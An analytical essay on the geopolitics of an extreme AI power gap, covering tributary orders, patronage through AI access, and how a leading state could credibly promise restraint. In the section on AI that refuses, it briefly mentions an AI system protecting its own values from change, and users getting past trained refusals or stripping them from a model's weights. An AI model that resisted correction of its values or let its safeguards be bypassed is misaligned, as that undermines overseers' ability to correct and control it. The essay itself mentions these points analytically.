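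A joint project would start far behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries together roughly 10 per cent. Those other countries could not match the United States even if they pooled everything they had. But pooling would help them more than that figure suggests, because training a frontier model takes a large amount of computing power in one project. Ten countries with 1 per cent each that could not train one separately might manage it together. They might then avoid depending on a foreign government for access to AI, even if they never caught up.

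A coalition that withheld supplies could put more pressure on the leader, and free-riding would matter less. The Netherlands, for example, could stop ASML's sales by itself, but it would face most of the retaliation, so the other members would have to compensate and defend it. Such a coalition would be much harder to form against the United States, which protects most of the countries involved, than against China.

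Governments have done little on this scale so far. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres. A month earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States over four years. Canada and Germany set up a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to cooperate on AI and reduce their dependence on others.

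More governments have moved closer to the leader, as Wohlforth's argument would suggest. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia joined, and India followed in February 2026. South Korea has its own programme to develop AI models, but it relies largely on chips from Nvidia, which agreed in October 2025 to supply the country with more than 260,000. Many of these governments fear China or Russia more than they fear the United States, and the American lead is not yet large enough to show what they would do if the gap were extreme.

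Weaker states have occasionally resisted a stronger one together on issues other than AI. In January 2026 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. EU governments discussed retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and Trump withdrew his threat within days. American share prices had also fallen sharply, and he had just discussed Greenland with NATO's secretary general, so it is hard to know how much the European threat contributed.

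## Would weaker states accept a tributary order?

A state that cannot match the leading state, even in a coalition, might accept a lower rank in return for protection and trade. In a tributary order, weaker states acknowledge a superior but govern themselves at home. The best-known example is East Asia under China's last two dynasties, the Ming (1368–1644) and the Qing (1644–1911).

### How China's tributary system worked

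The political scientist David Kang describes two main institutions of the tributary order in the Association for Asian Studies' *East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries*. Through investiture, the Chinese emperor formally recognised a neighbouring ruler. Through tribute missions, that ruler's envoys brought gifts to the Chinese capital, exchanged news and discussed business between the two courts. The envoys knelt three times before the emperor and touched their heads to the floor nine times. The emperor often gave them silk and gold worth more than their gifts, according to China Hands' *Evolutionary History of the Chinese Tributary System* (2025).

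Paying tribute also gave access to trade. The encyclopedia entry *Tribute System* notes that Chinese governments had tied trade licences to tribute ceremonies on and off since the second century BC. The Ming banned private trade by sea until 1567, so foreign merchants often had to come with an official mission. In the early fifteenth century, the shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu signed himself "subject, the king of Japan" to win back this trade. Hui (2023) recounts in *‘Getting Asia right’* that generations of the Japanese elite condemned him for it.

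Korea and Vietnam generally kept their own laws, taxes and officials. Kang says their borders with China are still roughly where they were in the eleventh century, although Mongol and Ming armies crossed them and stayed for decades.

*The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of Kang's *East Asia Before the West* (2010), counts only two wars between China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from 1368 to 1841. China's Ming dynasty invaded Vietnam in 1407 and ruled it for 20 years before the Vietnamese drove them out. In 1592 the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi sent more than 160,000 troops into Korea, intending to go on to China. The Ming sent more than 100,000 soldiers to help Korea, their tributary, and the Japanese withdrew after six years.

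### Was it shared culture or Chinese power?

Kang thinks the peace lasted because these countries shared a Confucian view of the world in which China's higher rank seemed proper. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, credit this consensus rather than China's strength alone. For *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) examined the Vietnamese court's official history and found that Vietnam was at war with another state in only 27 of about 400 years. Its rulers worried much more about rebels and rival nobles than about China, and they sometimes asked China for help against rebellions. But the study cannot show that hierarchy caused the peace because, as the researchers acknowledge, China and Vietnam were in a hierarchical relationship throughout, which left no period without one for comparison.

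Hui objects to how Kang counts wars. Kang's six-entry list of major wars in East Asia leaves out the Manchu conquest of China, the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1637, and the conquest of Xinjiang, because he classes the Manchus and the Zunghar Mongols as nomads. Yet the Manchus founded the Qing dynasty, which he treats as the head of the Confucian order. The list also omits a Qing army's failed expedition to Vietnam in 1788. Adding that war and the two invasions of Korea would bring the number of wars within the Confucian order to five in 473 years. This is still few by European standards, since England and France alone fought each other more often in the same period.

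People on China's northern and western frontiers had a very different experience. In the 1750s the Qing almost wiped out the Zunghars, a people of some 600,000. Kang accepts that these frontiers were violent and attributes the violence to the nomads' different societies and beliefs.

The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang has a simpler explanation, which is that rank followed power. *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) covers the tenth to thirteenth centuries, when China had neighbours as strong as itself. The Song dynasty dealt with the Liao empire to its north as an equal. Their treaty kept the peace for more than a century, so East Asian states did not need a hierarchy to avoid war. When the Jin empire replaced the Liao and proved stronger, the Song emperor became a Jin vassal.

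In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Iain Johnston studies Ming strategy against the Mongols and disputes the common view that Chinese thought was averse to force. He attributes the Ming's readiness to fight largely to ideas, whereas Wang attributes it to the balance of power. In *The Tenacious Tributary System* (2015), Perdue denies that there was a single tributary system. He describes many separate relationships involving trade, force, diplomacy and ritual, which China's neighbours interpreted in their own ways.

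Hui's examples suggest that some of the deference was calculated. Vietnamese monarchs called themselves kings when they wrote to China and emperors when they addressed their own subjects. In the early fifteenth century, King T'aejong of Korea told his officials to serve the Ming with complete integrity, and also to strengthen their fortifications and store supplies. China gave up its claim to Vietnam as a lost province only after the Vietnamese defeated its occupation in the 1420s, and the Vietnamese ruler then sought investiture from the Ming emperor.

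Shared culture probably made this settlement easier, because both courts knew the ceremony and each could describe it to its own people as it liked. But Vietnam got good terms largely by proving that China could not easily rule it. A lagging state that could not resist in a comparable way might have to accept much worse terms.

### How protection turned into control in India

The British in India offered protection on harsher terms. From 1798 Richard Wellesley, governor-general of the East India Company's territories, pressed Indian princes to sign treaties known as subsidiary alliances. The Company stationed troops in a prince's territory and promised to defend him. The prince paid for the troops, dismissed any French officers, and let the Company control his relations with other states. A British official, called the resident, lived at his court.

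The prince's payments soon gave the Company further control. Hyderabad accepted such an alliance in 1798, and two years later its ruler, the Nizam, gave up territory to pay for a larger force. In 1853 a later Nizam had to hand over the administration of Berar, a cotton-growing province, because he owed the Company money for more troops.

Awadh, in northern India, lost its independence altogether. In 1798 the East India Company deposed Awadh's ruler, the nawab, a few months after he took the throne, and replaced him with an uncle who agreed to pay about a third more for protection. In 1801 the Company took roughly half of his territory in place of the payments and made him disband most of his army. In 1856 it annexed the rest, on the grounds that a later nawab governed badly.

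Thomas Munro, a Company officer and later governor of Madras, had warned in 1817 that the alliances themselves caused bad government. Indian rulers who oppressed their people usually had to fear a palace coup or a rebellion, but British troops now protected them from both. Kang and his colleagues think hierarchy attracts weaker governments partly because a patron helps them against rebels. Awadh's history suggests that the government's subjects may suffer badly as a result, and that the patron can later use their suffering as a reason to take over.

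The Company also used its power over succession to annex states. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, refused to recognise the adopted heirs of several princes who died without a son, and took over their states, including Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur.

British policy changed after the great rebellion of 1857, which had Awadh as one of its main centres. Several princes had helped to suppress it, and annexation now looked dangerous. In 1858 the British government replaced the Company and promised to take no more territory, and it later agreed to recognise adopted heirs. More than 500 princely states survived until 1947, but none controlled its own foreign policy.

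### Hierarchy as a contract

In *Regional hierarchy* (2009), the political scientist David Lake treats authority between states as an exchange. The dominant state provides order, and the citizens of the subordinate state accept its right to give certain commands. The bargain lasts only if the order is worth at least as much to them as the freedom they lose. Lake counts both alliances and colonies as forms of hierarchy, which differ in how much sovereignty the weaker side gives up.

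A made-up example shows what keeps such a bargain fair. Suppose a weak state produces 100 a year and would have to spend 30 to defend itself, so it would pay a patron up to 30 for protection, in money or in obedience of the same value. Protection costs the patron 5. The patron could instead annex the country and take 50 a year, but it would spend 45 on soldiers and officials, leaving a profit of 5. The patron therefore prefers to protect the weak state if it receives more than 10, and any payment between 10 and 30 suits both.

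Now suppose the weak state disbands its army and comes to rely on the patron's equipment, so that leaving would cost it 45 a year instead of 30. The patron can raise its price to 45 and the weak state will stay, even though it would have been better off never joining. Awadh and Hyderabad were in this position once they had given up most of their own means of defence.

The bargain would also be weaker if the weak state became cheaper to govern. If AI systems did the work of most soldiers and officials, and the cost of ruling the country fell from 45 to 10, the patron would make a profit of 40 by annexing it. The patron would then prefer annexation unless the weak state paid it at least 45.

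Lake's main evidence for his theory is that subordinate states spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than states outside such hierarchies. According to Williams in *Rules and Enforcement*, Lake measured subordination to the United States by American troops per head, whether a state had other allies, its monetary links to America, and its dependence on American trade. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015), in *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, similarly find that most countries that hosted American troops between 1950 and 2005 tended to have lower defence burdens, although the effect varied by region.

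These results fit Lake's contract, but states might also spend less because an ally protects them, whether or not they accept its authority. Low spending also doesn't prove that the bargain is good, because it makes leaving harder. The nawab of Awadh, for example, spent very little on his own army after 1801.

Members of the American hierarchy have usually been able to leave. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty on American bases, and the United States closed its last base there the following year. The Soviet Union, by contrast, invaded Hungary when it tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956. American allies can also rearm if they begin to doubt the United States. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise spending on defence and related security to 5 per cent of output by 2035, partly because Donald Trump demanded it and partly because they were less sure of American help.

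### Access to AI as a form of patronage

A leading state could offer its clients AI models, chips and cloud computing (computing power rented over a network) as well as military protection. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that access will depend increasingly on strategic interests rather than the market, and that states will manipulate it through alliances and spheres of influence.

The United States briefly had a formal ranking of this kind. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced American chips with few limits, most others faced caps, and China, Russia and a few others could buy almost none. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and made deals with individual governments instead.

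In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, cloud services, models and applications, with support from government lenders. The programme's stated aims are to spread American standards and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Buyers do not have to support American foreign policy, but a government that ran its hospitals and ministries on such a package would find it expensive to switch.

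The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in this direction. G42, its leading AI company, removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024, much as Indian princes had to dismiss their French officers. In May 2025 the UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home with American chips. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the country has given up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access. Chatham House nonetheless calls it a valued partner rather than a vassal because it used its money, energy and location to win substantial concessions, but few other countries have as much to offer.

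China makes a competing offer. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and said China would share its technology with developing countries. Chinese companies also sell cloud services abroad and publish many of the best open-weight models. Open-weight models create less dependence than a subscription does, but a country that uses them may still need Chinese engineers, chips or updates.

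#### The risk of being cut off

The UAE's position depends on continued access, and patrons have already withdrawn digital services from countries that relied on them. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended its access to some commercial satellite images. It restored both within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, shortly after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the service after Nayara went to court in Delhi. No Indian authority had ordered the cut-off, which shows that a foreign government's decision can disrupt a company in another country through its suppliers.

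Chips on the client's soil would keep working if the patron cut the client off, unlike a model in the patron's data centres, but they would soon be outdated if the leader's chips were improving quickly. They might also contain hidden controls. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips had no "kill switches". A buyer without Nvidia's expertise would find that hard to check.

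Some governments try to avoid depending on one patron. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay choosing sides, align with different powers on different issues, and help reconcile competing rules for AI. These tactics only work if there are two powers to choose between. A government that ran its electricity grid on one supplier's AI might also be unable to switch suppliers in time.

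### Forecasts of client states

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts that middle powers will have little hope of competing in a race to superintelligence and little power to stop it. One option it considers, the "Vassal's Wager", is to side with a superpower and hope that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war with its rivals. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the wager would succeed only about a third of the time. Even after a win, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower violated its sovereignty.

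That forecast assumes that access to AI outweighs every other source of power and that the leader's advantage will keep growing once AI does most AI research. If both assumptions are right, a state could go from valued ally to helpless client within a few years without changing any of its own policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* agrees that middle powers might never catch up if AI could rapidly improve itself. Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage might then turn world politics "from anarchy to hierarchy".

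Clients would have more influence in a slower transition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines AI middle powers as places that have no frontier developer but whose markets or regulations affect how companies use AI. It reports Anton Leicht's warning that these powers could end up on a "permanent periphery" if they try to constrain frontier AI through domestic rules or to become self-sufficient. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that they are very unlikely to build frontier AI and should negotiate deals to import it.

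A more optimistic essay, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, argues, as Davidson does, that most of the inputs AI must be combined with are outside the United States. If American companies also competed to sell similar AI systems, much of the economic gain might go to their customers abroad. Chatham House likewise sees trends, including a defence technology boom, that could make it harder for one or two states to dominate the industry. Both arguments would be much weaker if the leading state could build the factories itself, or if its government decided whom its companies could sell to.

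### When would the bargain last?

A very rich leading state could afford to be as generous as the Chinese emperors. If its economy were 500 times as large as a client's, it could provide AI services worth a tenth of the client's income for 0.02 per cent of its own. In return it might want support at the United Nations, a ban on its rival's bases, or inspections of laboratories that could make biological weapons. Many governments would probably accept these terms, especially if refusing would leave them with older AI than their neighbours had.

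A tributary order would be most likely to last if the leader wanted only a few things that a client could supply without losing control of its government. The client would also need enough chips, soldiers and trained officials of its own to survive if the leader cut it off. Having a second leading state to turn to would help, but it would also make each patron more suspicious of its clients. The kingdom of Ryukyu, in what is now Okinawa, paid tribute to China while secretly controlled by a Japanese lord from 1609. It survived this way for more than two and a half centuries, until Japan annexed it in 1879 and China was too weak to prevent it.

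If only one state led, and its machines could govern cheaply, a client's survival would depend mostly on the leading state's preferences. That state might have no reason to annex a country that already obeyed it, so peace and borders could last. Self-government would be much less secure. A client that needed permission to make an alliance, choose a supplier or regulate an AI system would already have lost some of it, and the leading state could add further conditions one at a time. The leading state's AI could also keep an unpopular client government in power. The bargain would then be with the rulers, although Lake's theory requires it to be with the citizens.

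A tributary order can also last a long time without weaker states accepting it. After invading Korea in 1637, the Manchus demanded princes as hostages, troops for their wars, yearly tribute and a halt to building fortifications. One of those princes later became King Hyojong, and in the 1650s he prepared for a war of revenge that he never began. Korea remained a Qing tributary until Japan defeated China in 1895. Fifteen years later, with no patron able to protect it, Korea became a Japanese colony.

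## Can a leading state credibly promise restraint?

A leading state that practiced restraint would not threaten other states' survival even when it could. Its clients would be much safer if they could trust it not to misuse its power, and so would a rival that it might one day be able to disarm. An extreme gap in power makes a promise of restraint especially hard to make credible, because other states need the promise most once they can no longer enforce it.

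Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. They argue that restraint would serve American interests because giving up a chance to dominate its rivals would lower the risk of a disastrous preventive war. They say governments should compare restraint with other ways to prevent such a war, but do not claim that it is the best one.

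### Two reasons to doubt the promise

Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem. The United States has to signal how it would behave once other countries could no longer hurt it, and its behaviour today may be a poor guide. A penalty that is large now might also become trivial. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of American output today, but would be only about 0.1 per cent after five years if output doubled every year.

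They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. Game theorists call a state's hidden preferences its "type", and most models of signalling assume that a state's type never changes. But voters replace governments, and leaders who sincerely want peace might change their minds once domination becomes possible. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, a record of keeping bargains made a strong state's promises more believable, but no government has a record of holding a decisive strategic advantage.

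### What would a believable signal have to cost?

A costly signal is an action whose costs reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest compare four kinds. A state ties its hands when it will incur a cost only if it breaks its promise, as when a public pledge puts its reputation at risk. It incurs a sunk cost immediately and an installment cost later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, whether or not it keeps its promise. It incurs a reducible cost immediately but gets the money back if it keeps its promise, as with a deposit.

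In the model in their appendix, a rival decides whether to attack before the leader gains its advantage. If each side would lose 20 units in a war now, and the rival would lose 100 if the leader later dominated it, the rival should attack when it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. An aggressive leader would gain 50 by dominating the rival and a restrained leader would gain nothing, but the rival does not know which kind it faces.

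The table shows what an aggressive leader would do if the rival did not attack.

| Signal | Leader's payoff if it dominates | Leader's payoff if it holds back | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | Dominates |
| Tied hands, with a penalty of 30 | 20 | 0 | Dominates |
| Tied hands, with a penalty of 60 | −10 | 0 | Holds back |
| Reducible cost of 60 | −10 | 0 | Holds back |
| Sunk or installment cost of 60 | −10 | −60 | Dominates |

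Tying hands works only if the penalty is at least as large as the 50 that an aggressive leader would gain. If the penalty is smaller, the leader can promise restraint, wait until it is strong and then break the promise. A large enough penalty lets the rival rely on the promise without knowing which kind of leader made it.

A sunk cost does not affect the leader's later choice, because the money is gone either way. It could still make a promise of restraint credible if only a restrained leader were willing to pay it. But a restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 50 from domination. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one.

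Large enough penalties are hard to arrange. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think such a state would still care somewhat about its reputation, because it could outgrow its rivals peacefully instead of ruling them as a tyrant. If peaceful growth gave the leader most of what it wanted, the 50 in the example would be smaller, and a smaller penalty would be enough.

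### AI that refuses, and laws that slow a president down

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make domination very difficult or impossible instead of expensive. For example, American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how their AI models should behave, and train the models to refuse to help plan a disarming strike. If every American system refused reliably, the US government could not use AI to dominate other countries.

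Nobody can yet guarantee that a leading state's AI models would refuse to help it break a promise of restraint. Users still get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. To trust the promise, a rival would have to check every powerful model it knew about, make sure nobody altered those models afterwards, and rule out secret data centres running others. Even a model that kept to its limits might contribute to ordinary scientific research that engineers later turned into weapons. The model would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, but an AI system that protects its own values from change is dangerous if those values turn out to be wrong.

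A specification that the government could evade might still be a useful signal. Patell and Guest suggest that the government could change it only through a public process, restrict access to versions without the limits, and audit any use of them. Controls built into chips could also keep the most threatening abilities out of AI systems altogether, but they would take several years to develop.

Other measures would need only new laws or appointments. A president could choose military leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, though foreign governments might not notice. The Pentagon could stop using a rule that lets it hide its most secret weapons programmes from all but a few members of Congress. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often order attacks without asking, as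 Trump did against Iran in June 2025.

Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have made presidents consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An automated strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within a day. The law would also have to cover covert operations, which a president can sometimes keep from most of Congress. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States would soon have them.

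### Deposits, shields and kill switches

Patell and Guest discuss three more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept today.

The United States could back a promise not to attack its rivals by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it did not control. It could use the chips remotely for as long as it liked, but if it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Money held in escrow would be a weaker guarantee, because the United States could behave well until it got the money back and then attack. For the arrangement to work, the chips would have to be valuable even to a much richer United States, and the host would have to act before American forces captured them. The hosts best able to resist American pressure might be rivals such as China, to which the United States would be least willing to send its chips.

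In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that their owner can use only for defence. A missile might disable itself if it entered another country's airspace, for example. Rivals would have to inspect such weapons, confirm that they made up most of the arsenal, and be sure that nobody could fool the weapons' sensors. A limit based on location would be easier to build than one based on who attacked first, since the weapon would only have to detect its own position. But even a purely defensive weapon can help an aggressor. A missile shield that fired only at incoming warheads would also protect its owner from retaliation after a first strike.

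Automatic degradation would punish the leader without anyone having to decide to. For example, a device might cut the power to American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The leader would have to be certain that a rival could not trigger the device with false evidence, and the rival would need to know that the leader had not built other data centres without such a device.

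The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. They returned in September 2025, although Russia and China called this illegal. But the snapback threatened Iran, and the United States faced no similar penalty when it left the agreement in 2018.

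### Guarantees built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how controls in AI chips could support international promises. A secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case, could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed or stop it from running anything that broke an agreed rule.

A balance of power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI. Some versions would be fairly easy to verify:

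- The chips could report or limit how much computing power went into training a model, though a state could still pull ahead with better algorithms.
- Inspectors could enforce a cap on a country's total computing power by tracking chip production, without any special hardware.
- States could share their best models, with each running the others' models on secure chips that prevented copying.
- Each bloc could have the power to disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew a digital licence. It might rarely use this power, but a lagging state could threaten to use it to make the leader slow down or share technology.

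A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead as long as it did not threaten other states' survival. In one version, the leader would promise not to develop anything that undermined their nuclear deterrents. Inspectors could look for known dangers such as large missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972. But to rule out a weapon nobody had thought of, they would have to monitor all of the leader's research. In another version, which would also protect states without nuclear weapons, the leader would promise not to deploy powerful offensive weapons of other kinds. It might be able to use secure chips to prove that its drones would reject orders to attack another country, but Aarne and Petrie consider this one of their most speculative ideas.

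A leading state would probably prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which would let it keep most of the benefits of its lead. A lagging state has good reason to insist on a balance of power while it still has some leverage. If it accepts the weaker sovereignty guarantee and the leader later finds a new way to threaten it, the lagging state will be too far behind to bargain for anything better.

Secure chips could help with the type shift problem, because they could be designed to accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states had signed them cryptographically. A new president then could not rewrite the rules alone. The United States could still start making chips without the controls, but other states would probably notice and have time to react. They would have much less time if robots could build a chip factory in months.

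States would also have to trust the chips. Rival blocs could each design one layer of the protective case, so neither would have to rely entirely on the other's work. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If 1,000 chips had been compromised and inspectors examined one in every 1,000 chips produced, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised chip. But a spy might need to compromise only one chip to steal a powerful model.

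### Binding institutions and the Baruch Plan

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that the United States made its power less frightening after 1945 by binding itself to international institutions. A state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to build a lasting order. The United States chose the third option, working through bodies such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund. These gave weaker states a regular say in American decisions and made sudden changes of policy harder, and in return those states accepted American leadership. The country's open political system also helped, because allied governments could follow its debates and lobby its officials.

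It is debatable how much these institutions bound the United States. It invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, and since 2019 its refusal to approve new judges has left the World Trade Organization's appeals body unable to hear cases. Fear of the Soviet Union also gave Western Europe a strong reason to accept American leadership. Ikenberry argues that a leading state accepts limits partly because it wants the order to survive its own decline. A state that expected its AI lead to be permanent would not have this reason, though one unsure how long its lead would last might.

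The United States also tried to negotiate limits on atomic weapons while it was the only country that had them. In June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

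Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own atomic programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States destroyed them, its scientists would have known how to make more. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, so Stalin might have refused any plan. But an agreement on AI could still fail over who takes the first risk, if the leader wanted to inspect its rivals' data centres before it limited its own.

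### Less need for trust

States could also try to make a broken promise less harmful. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, improve its intelligence about other countries' programmes, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

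Mazarr does not expect promises alone to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little, so he relies most on resilience. The United States would protect, disperse and hide its AI infrastructure, improve its cyber defences, and prepare society to keep working through disruptions. It would also maintain many ways to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also emphasises resilience, and they too take the Cold War as a model. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a core part of a competitive AI strategy.

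Resilience reduces how much a state has to trust the other side. If the rival in the earlier example could cut the damage from domination from 100 to 50, it could tolerate a 40 per cent chance of domination instead of 20 per cent. But hiding data centres makes it harder for the other side to check what happens inside them. Mazarr's plan also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither country gains an overwhelming lead at any one moment. The plan is therefore better suited to preventing panic as an extreme gap opens than to protecting a state already far behind.

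### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but have not made promises of this kind. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November.

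The US-China AI incident channel might, for example, let one government explain that an AI system had accidentally shut down a hospital in the other country. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to share. In mid-November the two governments still had details to settle, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

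Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

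A channel for communicating about incidents could keep an accident from becoming a war, whichever state was ahead, but it would not restrain a leading state. The agreement on human involvement has no announced penalty or means of verification, and it would not stop a person from ordering a disarming strike.

### Would the promise outlive the government that made it?

A rival could trust the current American government completely and still fear the next one, because American presidents have abandoned important agreements that their predecessors made. George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but Trump is due to leave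 office in January 2029.

Suppose each American presidential election carries a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a government that would use a decisive advantage to dominate China. The chance that at least one such government takes office is 19 per cent after two elections and 27 per cent after three. In the earlier example, a rival should attack if the chance of domination is above 20 per cent, so a promise that was good enough for two elections would not be enough for three. A large penalty might still restrain the new government. A penalty of 60 would stop a government that valued domination at 50 but not one that valued it at 80.

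Patell and Guest reply that a rival may not need complete reassurance. It might doubt that a decisive advantage was possible, or that the United States would get one. If China thought the United States had only an even chance of getting one, the 27 per cent risk would fall to about 14 per cent, and China should wait. The promise might also have to last only until China caught up. The treaty on missile defences lasted 30 years before a later president abandoned it.

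This reply is convincing while the future of AI remains very uncertain, but it weakens as the leader's advantage becomes obvious. A rival that was almost sure the United States could soon disarm it would need a much stronger guarantee, and the United States would have less reason to offer one.

It also applies mainly to states that could start a war the leader wants to avoid. The United States has a strong reason to reassure China, but it has little to fear from an attack by Kenya or Peru. Even a promise those weaker states could trust would protect only their survival, so the leader could still make smaller demands.
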